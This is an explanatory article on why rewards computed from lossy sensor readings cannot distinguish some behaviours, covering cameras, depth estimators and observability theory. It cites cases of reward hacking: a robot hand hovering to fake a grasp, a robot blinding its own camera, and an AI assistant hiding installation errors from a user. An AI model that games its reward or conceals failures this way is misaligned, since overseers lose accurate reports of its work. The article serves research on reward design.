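# Which behaviors a reward computed from lossy sensor readings cannot tell apart

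## What does it mean that a reward cannot tell two behaviors apart?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program returns a numerical score called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine to collect more reward. In a video game, the program can use the game's own score. Clearing a table has no built-in score, so designers of a table-clearing robot compute the reward from what they can measure, such as camera images, contact switches, text logs, or the judgment of a person who looks at these. Such measurements are lossy, meaning many different situations produce the same measurement. A reward computed from them gives those situations the same score, including the ones the designer would reject.

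*Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray about work OpenAI did with DeepMind's safety team, describes an early case. People trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by comparing short videos of its attempts. The hand learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the videos although the hand held nothing.

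*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method in full, though the hand appears only in the post. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network then fits a reward estimate to these choices, giving higher total reward to the clips the person was more likely to pick. The machine trains on that estimate while people continue to compare new clips. The method works well on many tasks (a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, in under an hour of human time), but the machine learns about the goal only through the clips. The written instructions for the people who judged the paper's robotics tasks included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

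### States, readings and classes

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. For the hand, it includes the ball's position, the angle of every joint, and the condition of the sensors, such as whether something blocks the lens. A *sensor map* is a function O that maps each state s to the sensors' *reading* O(s). The *reward* r is a function of the reading alone, so a state s earns r(O(s)). The *true value* u(s) is how good the state is by the designer's standard, and the training algorithm never receives it.

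Suppose two states s and s′ give the same sensor reading, so O(s) = O(s′). Then every reward function r that depends only on the reading assigns them the same reward, r(O(s)) = r(O(s′)).

The set of all states that produce a reading y is the *preimage* of y, written O⁻¹(y) = {s : O(s) = y}. Each state produces exactly one reading, so the preimages divide the states into non-overlapping classes, called a partition, and every state in a class gets the same reward. The roboticist Steven LaValle built a general account of sensing on these partitions, and in *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces* (2009) he calls two states in the same class indistinguishable. One of his examples is a detector that counts how many of n moving points lie inside a fixed region. It yields n + 1 classes, one for each possible count. A detector that also identified the points would yield 2ⁿ classes, which for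 four points means sixteen instead of five.

This ambiguity would remain even with a perfect sensor, because it comes from the mapping from states to readings. LaValle's plainest example is the pressure pad at the entrance to a parking garage. It reliably and accurately gives one bit of information, but that bit doesn't show what kind of car drove over the pad, exactly where, or how fast.

A noisy sensor can give several readings in the same state, so the preimages of its readings overlap and no longer form a partition. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (Zhang and Shell, 2021) gives the example of a robot in a world of three positions whose location sensor may be off by one. Counting the error as part of the state restores the partition, because each combination of position and error gives exactly one reading.

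### Behaviors and policies

A *behavior*, or trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions over time, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T). The sensors turn it into a sequence of readings O(τ) = (O(s₀), …, O(s_T)), and the reward for the whole behavior is a function R of that sequence, usually the sum of the rewards at each step. Two behaviors with equal sequences of readings earn equal reward because R depends only on the readings. If the readings differ at any step, the two behaviors are in different classes.

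Whether a record of behavior includes actions depends on who keeps the record. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) includes actions in its definition of indistinguishable paths because its subject is an agent that can use its own past actions to choose its next move. A person watching a video doesn't have a list of motor commands. For a reward, an action counts as a reading only if some instrument records it.

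A *policy* is the rule by which the machine chooses actions, possibly at random. Running in a given environment, a policy π produces each sequence of readings y with some probability P^π(y), and its expected reward is

J(π) = Σ_y P^π(y) R(y).

The policy enters this formula only through P^π. Two policies with the same distribution over sequences of readings therefore have the same expected reward, however different their effects on the world. Imagine one hand that grasps the ball in every episode, and another that grasps it in half of the episodes and hovers in front of it in the rest, with identical video throughout. Training on the video has no ground for preferring the hand that always grasps. (The converse does not hold. Two policies can reach the same average reward through different mixtures of readings, and then another scoring rule could separate them.)

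In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the case where the policy receives the full state but the human feedback is based only on sensor readings. Their analysis also addresses whether a reward network with more information than the person could tell apart behaviors that look the same to that person. In the 2017 method's robotics tasks, the reward network took numerical features from the simulator as input, not the clip, so in principle it could have scored a grasp and a hover differently. But it had to fit the choices of people who saw only the clip. Lang and colleagues model a person who chooses, with some randomness, according to the value they expect given the readings. They prove that with unlimited comparisons, and with readings that the state fully determines, the standard method recovers the score this person attaches to each sequence of readings, up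 to an added constant. Behaviors that produce the same readings therefore still get the same score.

However, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that there is always a reward on actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, though it is often too complicated to use. This reward is the average true value of the possible hidden states, weighted by how probable each one is given the record of past observations and actions. The equivalence holds when the agent's choices depend only on that record. The policy in Lang and colleagues' model receives more information than the record contains, so it can steer toward the worse states in a class, and the average then overstates the true value it delivers. The reward must also include the actions, because they provide evidence about the hidden state. For example, the motor commands that close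 the fingers around a ball differ from those that park the hand in front of it, and a reward that leaves out actions lacks that evidence.

### Loss in the sensor and loss in the score

A difference between two states can be lost in the sensor or in the scoring function. If O(s) = O(s′), the sensor didn't record the difference. If O(s) ≠ O(s′) but r(O(s)) = r(O(s′)), the readings differ but the scoring function gives them the same reward.

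Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes, and that closes its eyes. The reward rule counts visible messes, so it gives a covered camera and a clean office the same score. The camera readings presumably differ, since a covered lens produces a black image and a clean office does not look black. The information that separates the two cases is therefore lost when the score is computed from the readings. A sharper camera would not fix this, but a rule that withholds reward for black images would stop this trick without new hardware.

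In an example from Lang and colleagues, the sensor loses information. An AI assistant installs software for a user and can hide error messages by redirecting them. When the user sees no error message, the assistant may have left the system untouched, or it may have botched the installation and hidden the message. If the output is the same in both cases, no way of scoring the output can distinguish them, and the user needs another record to tell which happened.

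With the robot hand, it is harder to tell whether the images of a hover and a grasp were the same or the evaluators missed a difference between them. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth more easily. If the images were the same for all practical purposes, the lines made them differ, which would count as a repair to the sensor. But a hand closer to the camera looks a little larger and hides slightly different parts of the ball, so the pixels probably did differ. In that case, the lines only made an existing difference large enough for a person to catch in a short clip. The geometry of a single camera's view does erase some differences completely, but it is not clear that this happened with the hand.

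A better sensor cures only loss in the sensor, and even then only if the scoring function makes use of what the sensor adds.

### Ordering sensors by what they separate

LaValle defines exactly what it means for one sensor to be better than another. One partition is a *refinement* of another if each of its classes lies inside a single class of the other. A sensor O₁ *dominates* a sensor O₂ if the partition of O₁ is a refinement of the partition of O₂. Equivalently, some function g satisfies O₂(s) = g(O₁(s)) for every state s, so anyone who has the reading of O₁ could work out the reading of O₂. A designer can therefore compute from O₁ any reward that O₂ would have supported, by applying g first. LaValle cautions that g may be impractical to compute.

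The constant sensor, which gives the same reading in every state, is at the bottom of this order. It has one class, and any reward computed from it is a fixed number. The one-to-one sensor is at the top. It gives every state its own reading, so a reward computed from it can score the states in any way. LaValle's textbook section *Sensors* gives examples in between, for a world whose state is an integer. A parity sensor has two classes (odd and even), and a sign sensor has three (negative, zero and positive). Neither dominates the other, since the sign sensor merges 1 with 2, which differ in parity, and the parity sensor merges 1 with −1, which differ in sign. Most pairs of sensors are incomparable in this way, but all the partitions of a given set of states still form a single structure, the sensor lattice, in which any two sensors have a coarsest common refinement.

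A designer obtains that common refinement by recording both sensors' readings as a pair (O₁(s), O₂(s)). The states compatible with a pair of readings are those in the intersection of the two preimages. Adding a sensor can therefore split classes but never join them. For example, *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (Tiwari, Sakcak and colleagues, 2022) describes a probe that measures how far it has been compressed. The probe reads zero both when its tip rests lightly against a wall and when it hangs in free space, and a contact switch at the tip distinguishes the two situations.

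Dominance does not reflect price, and more information is not always desirable. Zhang and Shell consider tasks with privacy constraints, where a robot should not learn certain things.

### A hand, a ball and two sensors

In one example, a hand and a ball on a table can be in six states, and only a real grasp has any value. An idealized camera registers only whether the ball appears to be in the hand. A touch sensor in the fingertips registers whether anything presses on them.

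| State | True value | Camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fingers closed around the ball | 1 | in hand | contact | in hand, contact |
| B. Hand in front of the ball, touching nothing | 0 | in hand | none | in hand, none |
| C. Hand in front of the ball, fingertips pressed on the table | 0 | in hand | contact | in hand, contact |
| D. Hand beside the ball, touching nothing | 0 | apart | none | apart, none |
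| E. Hand beside the ball but nearer the camera, touching nothing | 0 | apart | none | apart, none |
| F. Hand beside the ball, fingertips pressed on the table | 0 | apart | contact | apart, contact |

The camera sorts the behaviors into the classes {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. If the designer rewards the reading "in hand", a grasp and both kinds of hover get the same reward. The touch sensor sorts them into {A, C, F} and {B, D, E}. A reward for contact excludes the idle hover B but includes F, where the hand leans on the table nowhere near the ball. Neither sensor makes all the distinctions the other makes, since only touch separates A from B and only the camera separates A from F.

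With both sensors, the classes are the intersections {A, C}, {B}, {D, E} and {F}. The idle hover, B, now has its own reading, so a reward that requires both contact and the right image will exclude it. A reward that uses only the camera will still reward B, even though the combined reading now distinguishes it from A and C. A and C still share a reading, so a hand that blocks the view of the ball while pressing on the table earns as much as a hand that holds the ball, under every reward computed from these two sensors.

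### When merging does no harm

States D and E also remain merged, but this loses nothing because both are worth zero. In general, merging loses nothing when all states with the same reading have the same true value, that is, when u(s) = u(s′) whenever O(s) = O(s′). The designer can then set r(y) to the value shared by all states with reading y, and the reward equals the true value everywhere. If any two states with the same reading differ in true value, no function of the reading reproduces u. Since u is itself a map from states to numbers, the condition in LaValle's terms is that the sensor dominates u. The same condition applies to behaviors, with sequences of readings in place of single readings.

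The *spread* of a class is the difference between the highest and lowest true value inside it. Merging is harmless when every spread is zero. When a spread is positive, an optimizer can choose a behavior with lower true value and still get the same reward. In the table, with both sensors in place, {D, E} has spread 0 and {A, C} has spread 1.

The number of readings is a poor guide to whether a condition of this kind holds. Zvizdenco and colleagues describe an agent on a line of five places with its goal in the middle. Two readings that give the distance to the goal, one step or two, leave out the direction the agent needs. Two readings that give the side, left or right, merge places at different distances, but the agent does as well with them as with full knowledge of its position. In this problem the right action has to be constant across a class, whereas for a reward the true value has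 to be constant.

Designers sometimes make it harmless for a reward to treat two behaviors alike by changing what they count as valuable. The standard versions of the robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues used include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because a person watching video clips of the robot cannot see torques directly. Two motions that look alike but strain the joints differently then have equal value by definition. That is reasonable for a simulated robot, which has no motors to wear out. For the owner of a physical robot, the two motions would still differ in true value, and a person watching the clips still could not tell them apart.

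## Which scenes look the same to one camera?

A camera is a sensor map from the scene in front of it to an image, and geometry largely determines which scenes produce the same image. The usual model is the pinhole camera, in which all light passes through one point, the camera center. This model only approximates a real camera because it leaves out lens distortion and blur, but a better lens would not remove any of the losses of information described here.

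### One pixel for a whole ray

Measure positions from the camera center, with X to the side, Y upward and Z, the depth, straight ahead. Place the image plane at a distance f in front of the center, where f is the focal length in pixels. The ray from the center to a point (X, Y, Z) crosses this plane at a horizontal position x. It forms two similar triangles, a large one with sides X and Z and a small one with sides x and f, so x/f = X/Z. The same argument works vertically, which gives

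x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z.

Multiplying all three of the point's coordinates by a positive number t moves it along its ray. Its new image position is f(tX)/(tZ) = fX/Z, the same as before. Every point on the ray therefore lands on the same pixel, which records the point's direction but not its distance.

With a focal length of f = 500 pixels, a ball 2 m away and 0.2 m to the side appears at x = 500 × 0.2/2 = 50, and a gripper 1 m away and 0.1 m to the side appears at the same position, x = 500 × 0.1/1 = 50. If a designer tests for grasping by checking that the gripper and ball share a pixel, the robot earns full reward with the gripper a metre short of the ball.

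Part of that loss comes from the score, which ignores other evidence in the image. A gripper 10 cm wide spans 50 pixels at 1 m and 25 pixels at 2 m, so a designer who knows its size can work out its depth. But the ball's size may be unknown. A ball 10 cm wide at 1 m spans 500 × 0.1/1 = 50 pixels, and so does a ball 20 cm wide at 2 m (500 × 0.2/2). An image of the gripper at 1 m with a 50-pixel ball therefore fits both a small ball in its grip and a large ball a metre behind it. A shadow, or a fingertip that disappears behind the ball, could still distinguish the two cases, unless the back of the hand blocks the view of both, as it may when a robot hand hovers in front of its target.

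### Scale and focal length

The same cancellation works for a whole scene. If everything becomes k times larger and k times farther away, each point moves along its own ray and the image stays the same. Xiangli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Arc de Triomphe!*, point out that a tourist photo of the Paris monument cannot completely rule out a cleverly built toy scene. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, describe a photograph of a blank wall that may be 1 m or 5 m away. A reward computed from that photograph would be the same whether a robot had stopped 1 m from the wall, as its task required, or 5 m away. Knowing any one length in the scene would fix the scale of the rest.

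A second ambiguity arises when the focal length is unknown, as it often is for video from many sources. Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, express it as the identity (sf)X/Z = fX/(Z/s). A camera with focal length sf projects a point to the same position as a camera with focal length f would if the scene were s times shallower. Widths stay the same and only depths shrink, so at s = 2 a car 4.5 m long becomes 2.25 m long. The same ambiguity affects a robot that has to open a drawer by 40 cm. A cabinet at 2 m with its drawer front at 1.6 m, seen through a lens with f = 1000, projects to the same positions as a cabinet at 1 m with its drawer front at 0.8 m, seen through a lens with f = 500. In the second scene the drawer is open by only 20 cm.

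Familiar shapes help here, since few cars are 2.25 m long and most cabinets have right angles. But a flat wall facing the camera is still a flat wall facing the camera after squashing, so Noor and Arifin conclude that no method can resolve this case without knowing the camera.

### Behind and inside

A camera ray ends at the first opaque surface it meets. Anything behind or inside that surface can change without changing the image, except through indirect signs such as shadows and reflections.

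In insertion tasks, different scenes can look the same to a camera at the moment that decides success. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one task, a robot pushes a USB connector into a port, and the connector's body hides the port from the robot's wrist camera. In another, the robot has to seat a key in a lock at the correct depth. The researchers used identical-looking keys of different lengths so that the robot would have to rely on force signals.

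An ordinary camera also cannot tell whether an opaque container has been filled, because full and empty cans look alike from outside. *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* (2025) infers the liquid level from the container's vibrations, which differ with the fill level. A loudspeaker plays a sound for about two seconds, and an instrument measures from a distance how the container vibrates at three points on its surface. A model trained on five Coke cans could infer the level in a sixth.

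### Silhouettes and the visual hull

Some scoring programs keep only an object's silhouette, the region it covers against the background. One silhouette shows that the object lies inside a cone that starts at the camera center. A coin facing the camera, a ball, and a long tapering rod pointing at the camera can all have the same round outline. Silhouettes from other viewpoints add cones, and the object must lie where all the cones overlap.

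Laurentini (1994), in *The visual hull concept for silhouette-based image understanding*, asked which parts of an object with hollows affect its silhouettes. The *visual hull* is the largest object that produces the same silhouettes as the real one from every permitted viewpoint. *Visual Hull*, a project page from his group, explains it with a physical construction in which someone fills the object's hollows with soft material, then scrapes with a straight ruler that grazes the hard surface in every possible way. The filling that the ruler cannot reach is part of the visual hull, and no silhouette from outside reveals whether it is there.

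An empty bowl and a bowl filled to the rim with rice have identical silhouettes from every side, because every line of sight that passes through the space below the rim also hits the bowl. A reward computed from silhouettes is therefore the same whether or not a robot has filled the bowl. A heap above the rim would be visible in a silhouette, as would the hole in a mug's handle, because some lines of sight pass through the hole.

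The project page also states that a point of the hull certainly belongs to the object exactly when some straight line touches the hull there and nowhere else. Points on the bowl's rim meet this condition, but points in the middle of the level top don't, because any line that touches the top there either runs along it or enters the hull.

A camera looking down into the bowl would record the color and shading of the rice, so a designer could recover the information that an outline leaves out by scoring the whole image.

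### Flattened shapes

Shading has an ambiguity of its own. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, considered a matte object seen from far away, under distant lights of unknown direction and strength. From far away the lines of sight are nearly parallel, so depth hardly affects apparent size. Let d(x, y) be the depth of the surface at image point (x, y), and change the surface to

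d′(x, y) = λd(x, y) + μx + νy, with λ > 0.

A λ below 1 flattens the shape and a λ above 1 stretches it, while μ and ν add a tilt. Belhumeur and colleagues prove that every such shape, with suitable surface color and lighting, gives exactly the same image as the original.

The case without tilt shows why. The brightness of a matte surface at a point is b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃. The vector b is perpendicular to the surface, and its length is the albedo, the share of light that the surface reflects. The vector s gives the direction and strength of the light. After the surface is flattened, the vector (b₁, b₂, b₃/λ) is perpendicular to it. If the light also changes to (s₁, s₂, λs₃), the factors of λ cancel and the brightness stays the same at every point. The length of the new b is the albedo the flattened surface needs. For example, if the original has a uniform color and λ = 0.5, a patch that sloped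 at 45 degrees has to be about a fifth darker than a patch facing the camera. Shadows also match, and the result holds for any number of lights because the brightness from each one adds up.

In practice, the change of color may hardly matter. Belhumeur and colleagues rendered human heads with depth scaled by a factor λ between 0.5 and 1.5, without changing the albedo. The frontal images gave few clues to the true shape, but a tenfold flattening was visible in the shading. Small movements of unknown size don't reveal the flattening, because a flattened object that turns farther produces the same motion in the image.

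This ambiguity affects robots that must carve or press a relief to a given depth. A robot that carves a face half as deep as ordered could get the same score from frontal photographs as one that carves it correctly. The ambiguity arises only when the lighting is unknown, so a workshop with fixed lamps in known places can remove it. Highlights on shiny surfaces can also resolve it, according to *Self-calibrating Photometric Stereo by Neural Inverse Rendering* (2022). *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) contains a theorem about a related ambiguity in which the viewpoint also varies: under ambient light, only projective distortions of the scene and cameras remain ambiguous.

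### What a learned depth estimator adds

Neural networks can learn to judge distance from a single photograph, as people do. A *depth estimator* takes one image and predicts the distance at each pixel, often in metres. If two scenes produce the same image but differ in depth, the prediction is wrong for at least one of them. The network uses a prior, meaning what it learned from earlier examples, to pick a likely scene from those that match the image. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, reports that the latest estimators learn from tens of millions of images.

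*Deep Photometric Stereo for Non-Lambertian Surfaces* (2020) reports an experiment in which a lighting estimator received images of two surfaces related by a bas-relief transformation. The images were the same, so the network gave the same answer for both. That answer was close to the correct lighting for the surface with uniform color, presumably because the other surface had a color pattern that seldom occurs in the real world.

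Noor and Arifin use a simple model to describe how a network's prior pulls its guess of focal length toward the training average. Suppose the logarithm of the focal length has mean m and variance τ² across the training cameras, and an image gives a noisy measurement v of it with error variance σ². The guess with the smallest expected squared error is m + ρ(v − m), where ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). ρ is 1 when the measurement is exact and falls toward 0 as the noise grows, which keeps the guess near m. They tested this by cropping photos and enlarging the crops, which has the same effect as a longer lens and moves nothing in the scene. After a threefold zoom, three models that estimate focal length themselves raised their estimates by factors of only 1.63 to 2.05. Depth Anything V2, a widely used model that works from pixels alone, placed the scene at about 0.35 of its earlier distance, almost as if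 the camera had moved to a third of the distance. When the researchers gave another model, Depth Pro, the true focal length, its error nearly vanished.

Priors work well in ordinary rooms. Jiang and colleagues compared 11 recent models on recordings from one depth camera, giving each model the camera's true settings. In an office with desks, monitors and a teddy bear, the models placed 84 to 96 percent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. In front of boards that were bare or carried posters, that fell to 16 to 40 percent, although almost all the models recovered the shape of the boards. On the recordings with posters, the models typically underestimated distance by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3. These were separate recordings with different camera paths, so the posters may not be the whole cause.

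Training data matters too. Xiangli and colleagues found that a leading model, MoGe-2, estimated the Arc de Triomphe to be 18.8 m wide instead of 44.8 m, but gave the tourists in front of it a plausible height. They attribute this to training data that comes mostly from street vehicles, short-range indoor scanners and synthetic scenes. After further training on landmarks and stereo imagery with known scale, the model estimated the width at 43.4 m.

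A pixel records the direction light came from but not the distance, so a flat picture in the right position can send the camera the same light as a solid scene. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested depth models on printed pictures, screens and painted surfaces. Three models that give distances in metres were off by 28 to 52 percent on average. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art and similar illusions, and found that leading models predicted solid structure on the flat surfaces. In one example, the model correctly treated a painted road as flat when given the whole scene, but predicted an obstacle when given only a crop of the painted part.

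All these tests use scenes that someone chose in advance. A policy in training produces its own scenes, and a reward based on estimated depth reinforces those where errors in the estimate raise the reward. Some of these errors look easy to produce. Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of images from the same robot-arm viewpoint, with and without objects on a table. Adding objects lowered the distance estimates of all 11 models, by roughly 11 to 19 percent on average, and the estimates fell even for the background, which had not moved. This made most models more accurate, because they had overestimated the distance to the empty table. But a robot rewarded for a short estimated distance could increase its reward by putting objects in view. Jiang and colleagues did not train a policy, so whether one would learn to do this is untested.

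Further training can also replace one weakness with another. Noor and Arifin trained Depth Anything V2 to give consistent distances under zoom, and its zoom error on street scenes fell sharply. But the model had learned to treat blur as a sign of zoom. Blurring an image without zooming changed the model's distance estimates by 29.6 percent, up from 1.1 percent before the training. Adding a training term for blurred images cut this to 4.9 percent but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary photos.

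In *Nabla-R2D3*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a generator of 3D objects on scores computed from rendered images. One score used a single-view estimator, a network that infers from one image which way each part of a surface faces, and measured how well the object's actual surface agreed with that estimate. The generator can raise this score by making a better shape or by making a shape that matches a wrong estimate. Liu and colleagues report that simpler training methods than their own either struggled to converge or led to reward hacking, and that one produced objects whose sides were inconsistent with each other. It is unclear how much of this came from wrong estimates of geometry, since several of the scores concerned only appearance.

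## Does watching over time separate them, and what if the optimizer chooses the actions?

Readings collected over time can separate states that a single reading merges, as long as the hidden part of the state eventually affects something the sensors measure. For example, two photographs of a cart taken a second apart show how fast it is moving, which a single photograph does not. Control theory, the study of how to steer machines using measurements, has an exact test for when this works. The test comes from Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), which introduced the concept of observability. Kalman wanted to reconstruct a machine's unmeasurable variables from the measurable ones.

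### Kalman's rank test

Let the state be a list of n numbers, x(t). Suppose that each time step multiplies it by a fixed matrix A, and that the sensors give a fixed mixture of its entries:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) and y(t) = Cx(t).

The matrix C maps the state x(t) to the sensor reading y(t), so the readings are y(0) = Cx(0), y(1) = CAx(0), y(2) = CA²x(0), and in general y(t) = CAᵗx(0).

Now compare two starting states x and x′ whose difference is d = x − x′. Their readings at time t differ by CAᵗd. They give the same readings forever exactly when d lies in the kernel of each of the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on, where the kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors that it maps to zero. Only the first n of these matrices matter. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is a weighted sum of I, A, …, Aⁿ⁻¹, so a vector that C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ all map to zero stays at zero under every later matrix in the list. Stack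 these n matrices, with a semicolon marking each new row:

M = [C; CA; …; CAⁿ⁻¹].

If M has rank n, its kernel contains only d = 0, so the readings determine the starting state and the system is observable. If the rank is lower, the readings cannot distinguish x from any state x + d with Md = 0. These states form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through x. Each new reading may separate more states, but this stops after at most n readings. A longer recording can average out noise, but it cannot shrink the kernel further.

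Let p be the cart's position and v its velocity, with p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t). A position sensor has C = [1 0] and CA = [1 1]. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. The first two readings give the initial state, with p(0) = y(0) and v(0) = y(1) − y(0). A speedometer has C = [0 1] and CA = [0 1], so the rank is 1, and the kernel consists of all shifts in position. A cart standing at its dock and a cart standing 10 m short of it give the same speedometer record however long they stand there, so every reward computed from that record is the same for both. A designer who knew where the cart started could add up the velocities to find where it is now, but the speedometer does not provide the starting position.

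A motor adds an input u(t), so that x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). If the designer knows the inputs, they don't change which starting states the readings can distinguish, because the designer can calculate what the inputs contribute to the readings and subtract it. So in a linear system, if one input distinguishes two starting states, every input does, as Hermann and Krener (1977) point out in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*.

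### Systems that are not linear

Hermann and Krener call two states indistinguishable if every permitted input produces the same outputs from both. Their version of the rank test replaces the rows of M with the gradients of each reading, of its rate of change under a constant input, of the rate at which that rate changes, and so on. If these gradients span all n dimensions at some state, the readings separate that state from its near neighbors.

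The test does not show whether the sensors can distinguish states that are far apart. In one of Hermann and Krener's examples, the state is an angle and the sensors give its cosine and sine. The rank condition holds everywhere, yet angles that differ by a full turn give the same readings under every input. A robot that has to open a valve by three turns could have this problem. Video of the handle shows how many turns the robot made, but a valve that started one turn open looks the same as one that started closed.

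In a nonlinear system, whether the readings reveal the hidden state also depends on the input. Suppose a sensor tracks the position of a closed box on a smooth floor, and the hidden part of the state is the box's mass m. If a robot pushes the box with a known force f, the box accelerates at f/m, so one push reveals the mass. If the robot never pushes the box, a full box and an empty one give the same readings forever.

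### A camera with an inertial sensor

Phones, drones and headsets often track their own motion with a camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU). The IMU contains gyroscopes, which measure the rate of rotation, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration combined with gravity. Each has a bias, an unknown offset that changes slowly. One camera cannot determine the scale of a scene, but a camera and an IMU together usually can, because accelerometers measure in metres per second squared.

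Hesch, Kottas and colleagues (2014), in *Consistency Analysis and Improvement of Vision-aided Inertial Navigation*, derived the kernel of the observability matrix for this pair, using a linear approximation around the true motion. For general motion, the kernel has four dimensions: three shifts in position and a rotation about the direction of gravity, which changes the heading. The camera measures only where landmarks lie relative to itself, so moving the device and all the landmarks together doesn't change the images. The accelerometers use gravity as a vertical reference, which determines the device's tilt, but rotating them all together about that vertical changes no reading. *Unobservable Subspace Evolution and Alignment for Consistent Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2025) describes the same four directions as the tangent space to a set of indistinguishable states.

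A reward computed from these sensors can therefore depend on whether a robot drove 10 m and came back, but not on whether it stands at particular map coordinates or faces north, unless the designer supplies information such as landmarks at known positions. *Multi-Visual-Inertial System* (2023) proves that adding more IMUs or gyroscopes leaves the same four directions unobservable. Knowledge about the surroundings can help. For example, the review *Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2019) reports that height becomes observable when a downward-looking camera tracks points on horizontal planes.

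Some motions hide more. Wu and Roumeliotis (2016), in *Unobservable Directions of VINS Under Special Motions*, prove that scale becomes unobservable exactly when the acceleration stays constant in the device's own frame of reference. Suppose the path and the scene both become α times larger while the timing stays the same. The images do not change. The true acceleration a becomes αa, and the accelerometer reading stays the same if the bias changes from b to

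b′ = b − (α − 1)a.

Over a short time a bias is nearly constant, so b′ is a plausible bias only if a is constant too. A car rounding a bend at steady speed, with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² and a bias of 0.1 m/s², gives the same readings as a car on a bend 5 percent larger, with an acceleration of 2.1 m/s² and no bias. A designer who knows that the bias is small can at least limit α here. On a straight line at constant speed, a is zero, b′ equals b, and every scale fits. A robot that drove 5 m then gives the same readings as one that drove 10 m past a scene twice as large, provided the recording leaves out their acceleration up to speed.

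If the device never rotates, its tilt also becomes unobservable, because a constant bias can look like a change in the direction of gravity. *NOCT* (2022) confirms the result for constant acceleration with a different method. It also finds that rotation about a single axis leaves one component of the offset between the camera and the IMU unobservable. Song, Richard and Olivares-Mendez (2025) report a problem with earlier conclusions about when motion reveals how the camera is mounted relative to the IMU.

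These motions are common, since ground vehicles often drive straight or turn steadily. *Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2021) warns that the resulting errors in scale can be catastrophic for controlling a robot, and adds a range sensor, which makes the scale observable without any acceleration. A known constraint can also restore observability. Li and Stueckler (2022) prove in *Observability Analysis of Visual-Inertial Odometry with Online Calibration* that tilt becomes observable again if the robot is known to move on a plane.

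A tracking filter can report low uncertainty about a quantity that the readings do not determine. Standard tracking software uses an extended Kalman filter, which repeatedly replaces the true system with a linear approximation around its latest estimate. Hesch and colleagues show that, because the estimates shift from step to step, the approximate system has only three unobservable directions instead of four. The filter then computes its uncertainty as if heading had been measured. In one of their simulated runs around a circle of radius 5 m, the standard filter's heading error went outside its reported uncertainty range, while the error of a modified filter that keeps all four directions stayed within its range. A reward computed from the standard filter's heading, with the reported uncertainty taken as correct, would depend partly on errors of this kind.

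These papers treat the motion as given, but a policy in training chooses its own motion and could settle on one that leaves distance or tilt undetermined. A reward based on estimated distance would then depend on the estimator's assumptions about scale, much as a reward from a single-image depth estimator depends on the network's prior.

### Inputs that no sensor records

Kalman's test assumes that the designer knows the inputs, but the readings behind a reward often leave out the policy's actions. The full linear system is

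x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t),

where D describes any direct effect of the input on the sensors. Take two behaviors with different starting states, different inputs, or both. Because the system is linear, the difference between them obeys the same two equations. The two behaviors give equal readings exactly when this difference, treated as a behavior of its own, gives a reading of zero at every step. An input that does this from a suitable starting state is an *output-nulling* input.

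Such inputs often have a simple form. A number λ is an *invariant zero* of the system if some nonzero state x₀ and some input g satisfy

(λI − A)x₀ = Bg and Cx₀ + Dg = 0.

Suppose the system starts at x₀ with input u(t) = λᵗg. By the first equation, Ax₀ + Bg = λx₀, so each step multiplies the state by λ and x(t) = λᵗx₀. By the second, y(t) = λᵗ(Cx₀ + Dg) = 0. The reading therefore stays at zero while the state dies away if |λ| < 1 or grows without limit if |λ| > 1. If g = 0, the system fails Kalman's test, but a system that passes can still have this hidden motion with a nonzero g.

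### Hidden growth in a system that passes the test

A small example has a visible quantity p and a hidden quantity h:

p(t+1) = h(t) + u(t), h(t+1) = h(t) − 0.5u(t), y(t) = p(t).

For example, h could be corrosion inside a pipe and p the water seeping out of it, both measured as departures from normal. A negative input patches the outside, which reduces the seepage but traps water, adding half as much corrosion. A positive input opens the pipe for repair, which lets out water and removes corrosion.

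Here C = [1 0] and CA = [0 1], so M has rank 2 and the system is observable. If nobody touches the pipe, the first reading gives p(0) and the second gives h(0).

Now let the policy choose u(t) = −h(t), a patch that exactly covers the corrosion. Then p(t+1) = 0 and h(t+1) = 1.5h(t). The invariant zero is 1.5, with x₀ = (0, 1) and g = −1. Starting from a sound pipe, one small pulse is enough to set this off:

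| Step | Input u | Reading y | Hidden h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.015 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 3 | −0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 11 | −0.577 | 0 | 0.577 |
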